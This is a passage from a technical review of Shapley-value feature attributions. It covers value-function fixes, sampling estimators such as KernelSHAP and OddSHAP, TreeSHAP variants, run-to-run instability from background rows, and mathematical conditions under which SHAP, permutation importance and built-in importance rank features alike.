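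The critics who rejected Shapley values have since tried to repair them. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the misleading results to the value function and propose several replacements for it. One of these uses a similarity score instead of the classifier's output. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) defines this score as 1 if the predicted class is the same as in the original case and 0 otherwise. The value of a coalition is then the probability that the prediction stays the same.

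The similarity score corrects the Shapley values in some cases. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two binary features that returns 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it returns −1/2 or 3/2, depending on feature 2. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but the usual Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. With the similarity score, the values are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

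This fix does not work for the four-feature classifier. It has only two classes and the prediction is 0, so the similarity score is 1 minus the original output. The Shapley values therefore only change sign, and feature 4 still has the largest absolute value.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a stricter value function that does solve the four-feature example. The function is modelled on voting games and gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. Only coalitions that contain all of the first three features are worth 1, so each of those features gets 1/3 and feature 4 gets 0. Other groups have proposed scores that are also built from minimal sufficient sets but are not Shapley values.

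But the new value function gives no partial credit. A set of features that fixes the prediction in 99% of cases gets no more value than the empty set. The requirement that the prediction be fixed also covers every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in the data, so a feature can get credit for ruling out an impossible case.

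## How Shapley values are estimated, and how accurate the estimates are

The number of coalitions doubles with every extra feature. A classifier with 4 features has 16 coalitions, and one with 20 features has 1,048,576. Under marginal removal, the value of each coalition is an average over background rows, which supply values for the missing features. With 100 background rows, an exact explanation of one prediction takes about 105 million runs of a 20-feature classifier, or more than 100 billion runs of a 30-feature one.

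Analysts estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, or use an algorithm that exploits the structure of one type of model, usually decision trees. Small errors matter more for rankings than for attributions, because they can reverse the order of two features with similar scores.

### Sampling orders and cases

Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the attribution of feature *i* in case *x* as follows:

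1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Draw a random case *y*.
3. Build two artificial cases. In both, the features before *i* in the order take their values from *x*, and the features after *i* take theirs from *y*. Feature *i* itself takes its value from *x* in one case and from *y* in the other.
4. Run the classifier on both cases and subtract the score with *y*'s value from the score with *x*'s value.

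They repeat these steps *m* times and average the differences. The two artificial cases differ only in feature *i*, so each difference is what *i* adds to the features before it, with the remaining values taken from *y*. The average over all orders and all cases *y* is exactly the Shapley value, so the estimate has no systematic error. The estimate takes 2*m* runs of the classifier per feature, however many coalitions there are.

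In the earlier "1 OR 1" example, if feature 1 comes second in the order, both artificial cases have feature 2 set to 1, so the difference is 0. If feature 1 comes first, the difference is 1 when *y* is (0, 0), which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The two orders are equally likely, so each sample is 1 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 1/8, which matches the Shapley value found earlier.

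The number of samples needed follows from the variance of a single sample, σ². The average of *m* independent samples has variance σ²/*m* and is approximately normal when *m* is large. Of such averages, 99% fall within *z* = 2.576 standard deviations of the true value. Setting *z*σ/√*m* equal to the largest acceptable error *e* gives

$$m=\frac{z^2\sigma^2}{e^2}$$

A classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so each difference lies between −1 and 1, and σ² is at most 1. At that maximum, keeping 99% of errors under 0.01 takes about 66,000 samples per feature (Štrumbelj and Kononenko say approximately 65,000). Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The number of features does not appear in the formula, but the analyst has to repeat the procedure for each feature.

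Most explanations need fewer samples. In the OR example the variance is 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.11, so about 7,300 samples are enough. Across 23 datasets and eight types of classifier, the largest variance that Štrumbelj and Kononenko found for any feature was 0.44, which requires about 29,000. The hardest model to explain was a neural network trained on a puzzle called Monks2, in which the class depends on whether exactly two of six features have the value 1, so what one feature adds depends heavily on the others. Classifiers that had learned almost nothing were easy to explain, because their output hardly varied.

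On datasets small enough for exact calculation, about 1,000 samples per feature gave reasonably small errors, and more than 10,000 gave estimates very close to the exact values. By the formula, 1,000 samples with a variance of 0.1 keep 99% of errors under 0.026. This is accurate enough to distinguish an attribution of 0.3 from one of 0.1, but not to rank 0.05 and 0.04 reliably. The 99% applies to each attribution separately, so in an explanation with 20 features and independent errors, the chance that at least one error exceeds the limit is about 18%.

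When the target was to keep 99% of errors under 0.01, a laptop of the time produced most explanations in less than a minute each. The exception was a heart arrhythmia dataset with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the method was less suitable for models with several hundred features.

Sampling error also inflates mean absolute SHAP. If a feature's true attribution is zero in every case, but the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean absolute value will be about 0.016. Explaining more cases does not reduce this inflation, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. Only more samples per case will reduce it. The inflation is worst for features whose contributions vary a lot between coalitions, so it can change the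 ranking of the less important features.

### KernelSHAP

The method above uses each pair of classifier runs to learn about one feature. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses every run to learn about all of them. It computes the values of a sample of coalitions and fits a linear function to them:

$$g(S)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

The fit minimizes the squared differences between *g*(*S*) and the model's expected output *u*(*S*), with each coalition weighted by

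$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the function must match their values exactly. This makes *φ*<sub>0</sub> the average prediction and forces the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and that average.

If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even when the model is far from linear. This holds for the two players who earn 10 and 20 alone and 50 together. Both one-player coalitions have the same weight, 1/2, so the regression minimizes (10 − *φ*<sub>1</sub>)² + (20 − *φ*<sub>2</sub>)² subject to *φ*<sub>1</sub> + *φ*<sub>2</sub> = 50. The solution adds 10 to what each player earns alone, which gives 20 and 30, as before.

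KernelSHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has about 0.0014, one-seventieth as much. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs of the model than order sampling to reach similar accuracy.

When the regression uses only some of the coalitions, its coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. The regression still forces them to add up to the correct total, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual attributions are accurate.

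### Pairing coalitions with their complements

KernelSHAP is much more accurate if, whenever the analyst samples a coalition of features, she also evaluates its complement, which contains all the other features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this pairing helps and cites evidence that it does, including experiments by Covert and Lee (2021).

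Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has the same size but the opposite sign. The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. To see this, take any order of the players and reverse it. The players who came before *i* now come after, so in the even part the values before and after *i* joins trade places. Whatever *i* adds in one order, it subtracts in the other, and the average is zero. The odd part of a coalition's value is half the difference between its value and its complement's:

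$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl(v(S)-v(\bar S)\bigr)$$

In the two-player game, player 1 adds 10 if she joins first and 30 if she joins second. In the odd part of the game, the empty coalition is worth −25, player 1 alone is worth −5, player 2 alone is worth 5, and both together are worth 25. Player 1 then adds 20 in either order, so a single order gives her exact Shapley value. More generally, KernelSHAP with pairing is exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features, if the sample is large enough to determine the regression.

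Covert and Lee also proposed a version of KernelSHAP with no systematic error. Its estimates are right on average, but they can still be far off in a typical run. Fumagalli and colleagues tested an equivalent method against LeverageSHAP, a refinement of the original regression. The equivalent method's average squared error was between 3 and 700 times as large, depending on the model.

### OddSHAP and efficient sampling

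Fumagalli and colleagues built an estimator, OddSHAP, on the same idea. It samples pairs of coalitions and fits boosted trees to their values to find the most important interactions. It then fits a regression using only single features and interactions among odd numbers of features, since the others cancel. If the budget is below about ten coalitions per feature, it uses the boosted trees' Shapley values instead.

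The tests covered eight models with between 14 and 101 players, and 30 predictions from each. The players were mostly features, but also words or parts of an image. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error for three of the models, at about 100 coalitions per player:

| Method | Image classifier (16 players) | Breast cancer (30) | Health survey (79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0.011 | 0.148 | 0.217 |
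| Order sampling | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| OddSHAP | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the sampled values and then corrects for their errors. OddSHAP had the best average rank of the 11 methods across all eight models. With 10,000 coalitions, OddSHAP's mean squared error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, and 62 times lower on the breast cancer data. These correspond to typical errors about 2.5 and 8 times smaller.

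FFD-RD, a competing method that assumes no interaction involves five or more features, was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models but much less accurate on the neural networks. OddSHAP's running time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions unless the user caps the number of interactions.

In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the best way to sample coalitions. They show that many estimators, including KernelSHAP and its unbiased version, share a basic error formula. Each estimator behaves as if it started with a simple approximation to the value function and used the sampled coalitions to correct it. The error depends on how well the approximation fits and on which coalitions are sampled.

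Their method, EASE, chooses both to make this error small. It spends 20% of the budget on a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes where the approximation fits badly, then samples more coalitions of those sizes. On six real benchmarks, four of which involved explaining predictions, a simple version of EASE had the lowest error across most of the budget range. The gains were clear for an image classifier and smaller for three random forests on tabular data, where RegressionMSR came close. This fits the theory, because there is little left to correct when a simple approximation already works well. The broad comparison on simulated games did not include OddSHAP, so it is hard to say whether EASE or OddSHAP is better.

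### TreeSHAP and its two versions

TreeSHAP, the best-known family of algorithms for explaining decision trees with Shapley values, computes the exact values without listing the coalitions. It works on one leaf at a time and adds up the results, which is valid because Shapley values are additive. The same calculation covers forests and boosted models because they are sums or averages of trees.

The two versions of TreeSHAP remove features differently. The interventional version uses marginal removal with a set of background rows. The path-dependent version needs no background rows. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) describes this as a convenient approximation of conditional removal.

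In the path-dependent version, every leaf starts with a weight equal to its share of the training rows. Learning feature *j* multiplies this weight by a factor *γ*<sub>*j*</sub>. The factor is 0 if the case fails one of the leaf's conditions on *j*. If the case meets them all, the factor is 1 divided by the share of rows that pass at those splits. Features that do not appear on the path to the leaf have no effect. The algorithm then multiplies out a polynomial such as

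$$(1+\gamma_1y)(1+\gamma_2y)=1+(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)y+\gamma_1\gamma_2y^2$$

The coefficient of *y*<sup>*k*</sup> is the sum of the products for all coalitions of size *k*. Shapley's formula gives coalitions of the same size the same weight, so it needs only these sums. A path with 20 features takes 20 multiplications of this kind instead of a calculation for each of about a million coalitions. The running time of Linear TreeShap, a fast version of the algorithm, is proportional to the number of leaves times the depth of the tree.

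The path-dependent version has a serious drawback, which Filom and colleagues demonstrated with two decision trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings. A pair small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten training rows with two binary features: four rows are (1, 1), four are (0, 0), one is (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). The class is 1 only if both features are 1. Tree A splits on *x*<sub>1</sub> first and then splits the rows with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 on *x*<sub>2</sub>. Tree B does the reverse. Both trees classify every possible input identically. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

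| Features known | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Marginal removal, either tree | Conditional removal, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In tree A, if only *x*<sub>2</sub> is known, the algorithm sends half of the weight down each branch at the first split, because half of the rows have *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1. It does not account for *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 being more likely when *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1. If only *x*<sub>1</sub> is known, the second split does reflect the link between the features, because only rows with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 reach it. The Shapley values are therefore 0.45 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.15 for *x*<sub>2</sub> in tree A, and the reverse in tree B. Marginal and conditional removal both give 0.3 to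 each feature in either tree.

The difference remains over the whole dataset. In tree A, mean absolute SHAP is 0.325 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.205 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, and in tree B the two values are reversed. With marginal removal, every score is 0.25.

In tree A, the built-in impurity importance is 0.32 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.16 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, and tree B again reverses the scores. Path-dependent SHAP and impurity importance therefore agree on the ranking in both trees, although the function and the data treat the two features alike. They agree because both depend on the order of the splits and on the number of training rows in each branch. Interventional SHAP depends only on the function and the background rows, so it gives a more independent comparison with impurity importance.

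### Numerical errors in exact algorithms

An algorithm that is mathematically exact can still give inaccurate results, because computers round numbers. Linear TreeShap stores its polynomials as their values at a set of points and has to invert a matrix to use them. Li and colleagues show that this step can greatly magnify rounding errors. The matrix's condition number, which measures how much it can amplify small errors, is already above 100,000 for trees of depth 20 and grows exponentially with depth. In their tests, Linear TreeShap's error was up to 10<sup>15</sup> times as large as that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, which is equally fast. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so an error this much larger could leave few or no correct digits. The problem is worst for deep trees, which are common in random forests but unusual in boosted models.

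TreeGrad-Shap avoids the problem by writing the Shapley value as an integral. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a wider class of models, whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. This class includes tree ensembles, some kernel methods and the Cox model of survival times. It also includes logistic regression if the output being explained is the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

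In the simplest case, a coalition is worth the product of its members' factors *u*<sub>*j*</sub>, and the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}(1-t+t\,u_j)\,dt$$

The integrand is the expected product of the other factors when each of the other features is present with probability *t*. Averaging over all values of *t* from 0 to 1 gives each coalition its Shapley weight. With factors of 2 and 3, for example, the first feature's Shapley value is the integral of 1 + 2*t*, which is 2, and the second's is twice the integral of 1 + *t*, which is 3. The two values add up to 5, the difference between the full product of 6 and the empty product of 1.

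The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at *n*/2 well-chosen points (rounded up), where *n* is the number of features, gives the exact integral. Far fewer points usually give a close approximation, and QuadraSHAP calculates in advance how many will keep the error below a chosen limit. On a Cox model of brain tumour patients with 396,065 features, the exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. With an error limit of one in a million, it used between 41 and 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. The largest difference between the two sets of attributions was less than 0.0000002.

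QuadraSHAP cannot explain an arbitrary black box, because it works only when the factors are known. Its guarantee does not cover rounding errors or, more importantly, errors from the choice of background rows. The explanations of the Cox model used only 30 background patients.

### Sampling error and background error

Sampling coalitions and sampling background rows both make SHAP values change from run to run, so the errors they cause are easy to confuse. Evaluating more coalitions reduces only the coalition error, and the background error shrinks only with more background rows. The accuracy figures for OddSHAP on tabular data cover only the coalition error, because Fumagalli and colleagues used the same 50 background rows for the estimates and for the correct answers. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method reduces both errors as the number of samples grows, because it draws a new case *y* for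 each sample.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations change when an analyst reruns SHAP on the same model and the same case. They used four main datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. For each test case they ran SHAP five times, with a new random set of 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. (They also varied the training of the models, which is a separate source of disagreement.)

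The results below are for KernelSHAP and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. GMSC stands for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment problems.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
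| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | – | 24% |
| GMSC | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

The last column counts changes in which features make the top three, ignoring their order. On GMSC, the top feature varied across the five runs in 68% of cases.

KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, which covers every coalition of ten or fewer features. Three of the four datasets have no more than ten features, so their disagreement in the table comes from the background rows. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, so sampling the coalitions adds a second source of error. With the whole training set as background, the disagreement fell to about zero on the diabetes data. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in roughly 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks, which only the sampling of coalitions can explain.

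Adding background rows generally helps, but the improvement can be slow and uneven. On GMSC, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600.

The attributions changed much less than the rankings. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features have similar attributions, so small changes are enough to reorder them. For the typical German Credit case, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The paper's most striking example, a loan applicant with a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk, was an exception. Two runs had no top-three feature in common for this applicant, and one feature's attribution ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 over the five runs.

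To decide what counts as high disagreement, Hwang and colleagues compared the rankings with noisy copies of one shared ranking, rather than with completely random rankings. They generated the copies with a Mallows model, in which the probability of each copy is proportional to *q*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of feature pairs ordered differently from the shared ranking and *q* sets the amount of noise. They tried *q* = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and used the lowest resulting average disagreement as the threshold. For the sizes of the attributions, they used a random division of a fixed total among the features as the reference.

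Hwang and colleagues chose values of *q* around 0.4 because they roughly matched the disagreement in the data, so these references are not an independent standard. For the top-three results in the table, the threshold is also so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The raw percentages are easier to interpret. Two random rankings of ten features would have different top features 90% of the time, so a rate of 42.9% is far better than chance but still poor for an explanation of a loan decision.

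The results were worse with many features. On a version of the arrhythmia data with 278 features, the top feature differed in 34–38% of pairs and the top three in 78–84%. KernelSHAP used 1,024 coalitions, 100 background rows, and a setting that limited each explanation to ten features with nonzero attributions. Both kinds of error contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Stable but different explanations

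A user can make SHAP repeatable without making it accurate. One popular shortcut replaces the background data with a small number of cluster centres from the K-means algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But the K-means explanations often differed more than those from random background rows did from explanations that used the whole training set as background. For a decision tree on GMSC, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random background rows.

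Cluster centres are a different background population from the original rows, so they define a different game, and more sampling will not make explanations based on the two backgrounds agree. The use of cluster centres should therefore be justified. A random draw of 100 rows from the training data only has to be large enough, because it samples the original population.

Background error can also affect global scores. Averaging over many cases does not remove it, because analysts usually explain every case with the same background rows, so all the attributions share the same error. For example, if a linear model has a coefficient of 1 for a binary feature that is present in 5% of cases, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.095 with the full data as background. If a random sample of 100 background rows contains seven cases with the feature, the score rises to 0.113. With three, it falls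 to 0.077. Sampling variation of this size is ordinary. Common features with symmetric distributions are much less sensitive to it, so a poor background sample can change where rare features rank.

### What to check before comparing rankings

Before comparing SHAP with another measure, a user should find out which output the software explained, how it removed features, and which background rows it used. For boosted trees, SHAP values often explain the log-odds, while permutation importance may measure the loss of accuracy in the predicted labels. TreeSHAP users should also check which version they have, because the path-dependent one uses some of the same information as built-in importance. With tree algorithms, it is useful to check that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline, since a mismatch may indicate a numerical problem or a mix-up between output scales.

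The next step is to run SHAP several times with different background samples and different random draws of coalitions, and to compare the global rankings from these runs. This comparison uses the same measure of agreement as the later comparison between SHAP and the other method. If two SHAP runs have a rank correlation of only 0.9, and permutation importance is about equally noisy, the expected correlation between the two methods is roughly 0.9 even if their true rankings are identical. Fixing the random seed hides this variation without reducing it. It may not even hide all of it, since the seed setting in the KernelSHAP software that Hwang and colleagues used did not control the sampling of coalitions.

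If the runs give different rankings, the user can look for the cause by keeping the background rows fixed and increasing the number of coalitions until the ranking settles, then drawing new background rows and checking whether the ranking changes again. This can be slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for one run on GMSC with 9,000 test cases, 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions. A few hundred cases may be enough for a first check. If two features still swap ranks after that, it is safer to report them as tied than to count their order as agreement or disagreement with another method.

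## Mathematical results on when the three measures agree

Mean absolute SHAP, permutation importance and built-in importance can rank features differently even without estimation error, because their definitions differ. For simple models, one can calculate all three exactly and see which property of the model or data makes them disagree.

### Three choices that define a measure

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2024) describes an importance measure by three choices. The first is the removal rule, such as marginal or conditional removal. The second is the behaviour that the measure scores: a single prediction, the variance of the predictions over the dataset, or the model's performance. These two choices fix the value function *v*. The third is how much credit a feature gets for its interactions with other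 features.

A feature's pure effect is what it adds to the empty coalition, *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅), and includes no interactions. Its full effect is what it adds when all the other features are already present, *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N*∖{*i*}), and includes every interaction that involves the feature in full. The Shapley value is a partial effect, which divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

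Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with the score *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, where the features are independent and have means of zero. When all three features equal 1, the score is 5 and the effects are:

| Feature | Pure | Partial (Shapley) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 | 3 |
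| 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the score. The pure effects leave out the interactions, and the full effects count them two or three times.

The same scheme covers SAGE, the method that applies Shapley's rule to performance, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. The main measures compare as follows:

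| Measure | Removal | Behaviour | Interaction credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Marginal or conditional | One prediction | Partial |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Performance | Full |
| SAGE | Conditional in theory, marginal in practice | Performance | Partial |

Mean absolute SHAP does not fit neatly into the table because it does not divide a single value for the whole dataset among the features. It differs from permutation importance in which model behaviour it scores and how it assigns credit for interactions. Built-in scores fall outside the scheme because they depend on how the model is built as well as on its outputs.

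### Interactions and dependence as sources of disagreement

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use this framework to prove where disagreements come from. Take two measures that remove features in the same way and score the same behaviour. Their scores for feature *i* differ by

$$\phi_1(i)-\phi_2(i)=\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\ge 2}\bigl(w_1^S-w_2^S\bigr)\,\Delta(S)$$

Δ(*S*) is the interaction among the features in *S*, the part of *v*(*S*) that remains after subtracting the contributions of its smaller subsets. The weight *w*<sup>*S*</sup> is 0 for a pure effect, 1/|*S*| for a Shapley value and 1 for a full effect. If the value function has no interactions, all three effects are equal.

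These are interactions in the value function, which can exist even if the model has none. Suppose a model computes *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and predicts the outcome perfectly. The two features each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With neither feature, the mean squared error is 3.8. Under marginal removal, either feature alone cuts it by 2.8, and both together cut it by 3.8. The interaction is 3.8 − 2 × 2.8 = −1.8, which is negative because the features are partly redundant. Each feature has a pure effect of 2.8, a Shapley value of 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9 and a full effect of 1.

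Another of Herbinger and colleagues' theorems covers measures that differ only in how they remove features. For single predictions, the difference between the conditional and the marginal version is the attribution that the same method would give for the function

$$\delta(x,S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w_{x_S}(X_{\bar S})-1)\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where *X* is a random row and *w* is the ratio between how likely the missing values are given the known ones and how likely they are in general. If the features are independent, this ratio is always 1, which is why the two versions then agree.

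Herbinger and colleagues show both effects in the model 3*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> + 2*x*<sub>4</sub>. Features 2 and 3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, feature 1 is standard normal, and feature 4 is normal with a mean equal to *x*<sub>3</sub>. Feature 1 affects the output only by interacting with feature 2, so its pure effect is 0, its Shapley value is 1.5*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and its full effect is 3*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Feature 4 has no interactions but is correlated with feature 3. When *x*<sub>4</sub> = 1, its pure effect is 2 under marginal removal and about 2.76 under conditional removal, because *x*<sub>3</sub> is more likely to be 1 when *x*<sub>4</sub> is high.

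GRANITE is also an algorithm that splits the data into regions where two measures agree better. In this example, a split on feature 2 turns the interaction into a simple effect of 3*x*<sub>1</sub> in one region and −3*x*<sub>1</sub> in the other. Herbinger and colleagues tried the algorithm on hourly bicycle rentals with boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. After three levels of splits, the gap between permutation importance and the corresponding pure effect was 3–6% of its original size, and the gap between permutation importance and a conditional version of it was 2–5%. Both results fit the theorems, but some of the reduction is probably because features vary less within a region than in the whole dataset, which shrinks their importances and therefore the gaps between the measures.

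The theorems apply only to measures that score the same behaviour, so they can explain a difference between permutation importance and SAGE, but not one between permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP. A linear model is the easiest starting point for the second comparison.

### A linear score

Suppose a model's score is a constant plus *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …, and the features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations *s*<sub>*j*</sub>. The local attribution of feature *j* is *b*<sub>*j*</sub> times its distance from its mean. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. Mean absolute SHAP is therefore

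$$I_j=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;|b_j|\,s_j$$

For permutation importance, let *r* be the residual, the true outcome minus the score. Replacing *x*<sub>*j*</sub> with a value *x̃*<sub>*j*</sub> from another row changes the residual to *r* + *b*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x̃*<sub>*j*</sub>). Squaring this and averaging over the data gives an expected rise in squared error of

$$i_j=2b_j^2s_j^2+2b_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,x_j)$$

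If the residuals are uncorrelated with the feature, the last term vanishes and permutation importance is 2*b*<sub>*j*</sub>²*s*<sub>*j*</sub>². This is a constant times the square of mean absolute SHAP, so the two measures rank the features in the same order. The following example has three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
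| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.60 (36%) | 2.39 (55%) | 0.40 (9%) |
| Permutation importance | 8 (30%) | 18 (68%) | 0.5 (2%) |

SHAP and permutation importance both rank feature 2 first, but the raw coefficients rank feature 1 first. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation makes the built-in ranking match the other two. The shares of total importance still differ because permutation importance squares the effects. An analyst who drops every feature with less than 5% of the total would drop feature 3 using permutation importance but keep it using SHAP.

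Shapley values can also produce the permutation shares if they divide variance instead of explaining single predictions. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that for a linear model with independent features, the share of variance that a coalition of features accounts for is the *R*² of a regression on those features alone. When this *R*² is used as the coalition's value, the Shapley values are proportional to *b*<sub>*j*</sub>²*s*<sub>*j*</sub>².

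Permutation importance has a factor of 2 because it replaces a value with another random value, and the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. Replacing the value with its mean would raise the squared error by only *b*<sub>*j*</sub>²*s*<sub>*j*</sub>². This increase is the full effect in Fumagalli and colleagues' framework, which averages the predictions before computing the loss.

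The ranking does not depend on the features being independent, because neither formula contains their correlations as long as SHAP uses marginal removal. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also finds that correlations do not affect permutation importance in regression. By contrast, refitting the model without a feature reduces accuracy only slightly if other features carry the same information.

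To see how much this matters, add an independent third feature to the earlier model, so that it predicts *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>, all with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the first two:

| Measure | Features 1 and 2 (each) | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal removal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in error after refitting without the feature | 0.19 | 1 |
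| SAGE | 1.9 | 1 |

SHAP and permutation importance give the three features equal importance, refitting ranks feature 3 first, and SAGE ranks it last. The refitting and SAGE scores are closely related. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that the Shapley value of predictive performance is a weighted average of refitting scores over all smaller models. Feature 1 reduces the error by 3.61 if it is added before feature 2 and by 0.19 if it is added after, for an average of 1.9.

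The shape of the distributions matters more for the agreement between SHAP and permutation importance. A feature that is present in 5% of cases has a standard deviation of 0.218, but its average distance from its mean is only 0.095, or 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for a normally distributed feature. If this rare feature has a coefficient of 4, and a normal feature has a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, mean absolute SHAP ranks the normal feature first (0.48 to 0.38), while permutation importance ranks the rare one first (1.52 to 0.72). This happens because permutation importance here uses squared error, which gives more weight to a few large changes than an average of absolute values does. So the rankings can differ even if the model is linear, the features are independent and the predictions are perfect.

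### Log loss and accuracy

Squared error is not the usual performance measure for a classifier. One alternative is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Suppose a logistic regression uses independent normal features and its probabilities are correct. For a case with log-odds *η* and class *y* (0 or 1), the log loss is ln(1 + *e*<sup>*η*</sup>) − *yη*. Shuffling an independent feature leaves the overall distribution of *η* unchanged, so the average of the first term stays the same. Only the second term changes, and the loss rises by

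$$i_j=b_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_j)=b_j^2s_j^2\;\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

where *p* is the predicted probability. The expectation is the same for every feature, so the shares in the three-feature example are still 30%, 68% and 2%.

Measuring permutation importance by the drop in accuracy gives the same order of features but different shares. Suppose the log-odds average zero and their sign always gives the correct class. Shuffling feature *j* then lowers accuracy by arccos(1 − *q*<sub>*j*</sub>)/π, where *q*<sub>*j*</sub> is the feature's share of the total of *b*²*s*². In the example, accuracy falls by 25, 40 and 6 percentage points, which are 36%, 56% and 9% of the total drop and almost the same as the SHAP shares. Whether SHAP and permutation importance agree on the size of the differences between features therefore depends partly on the performance measure.

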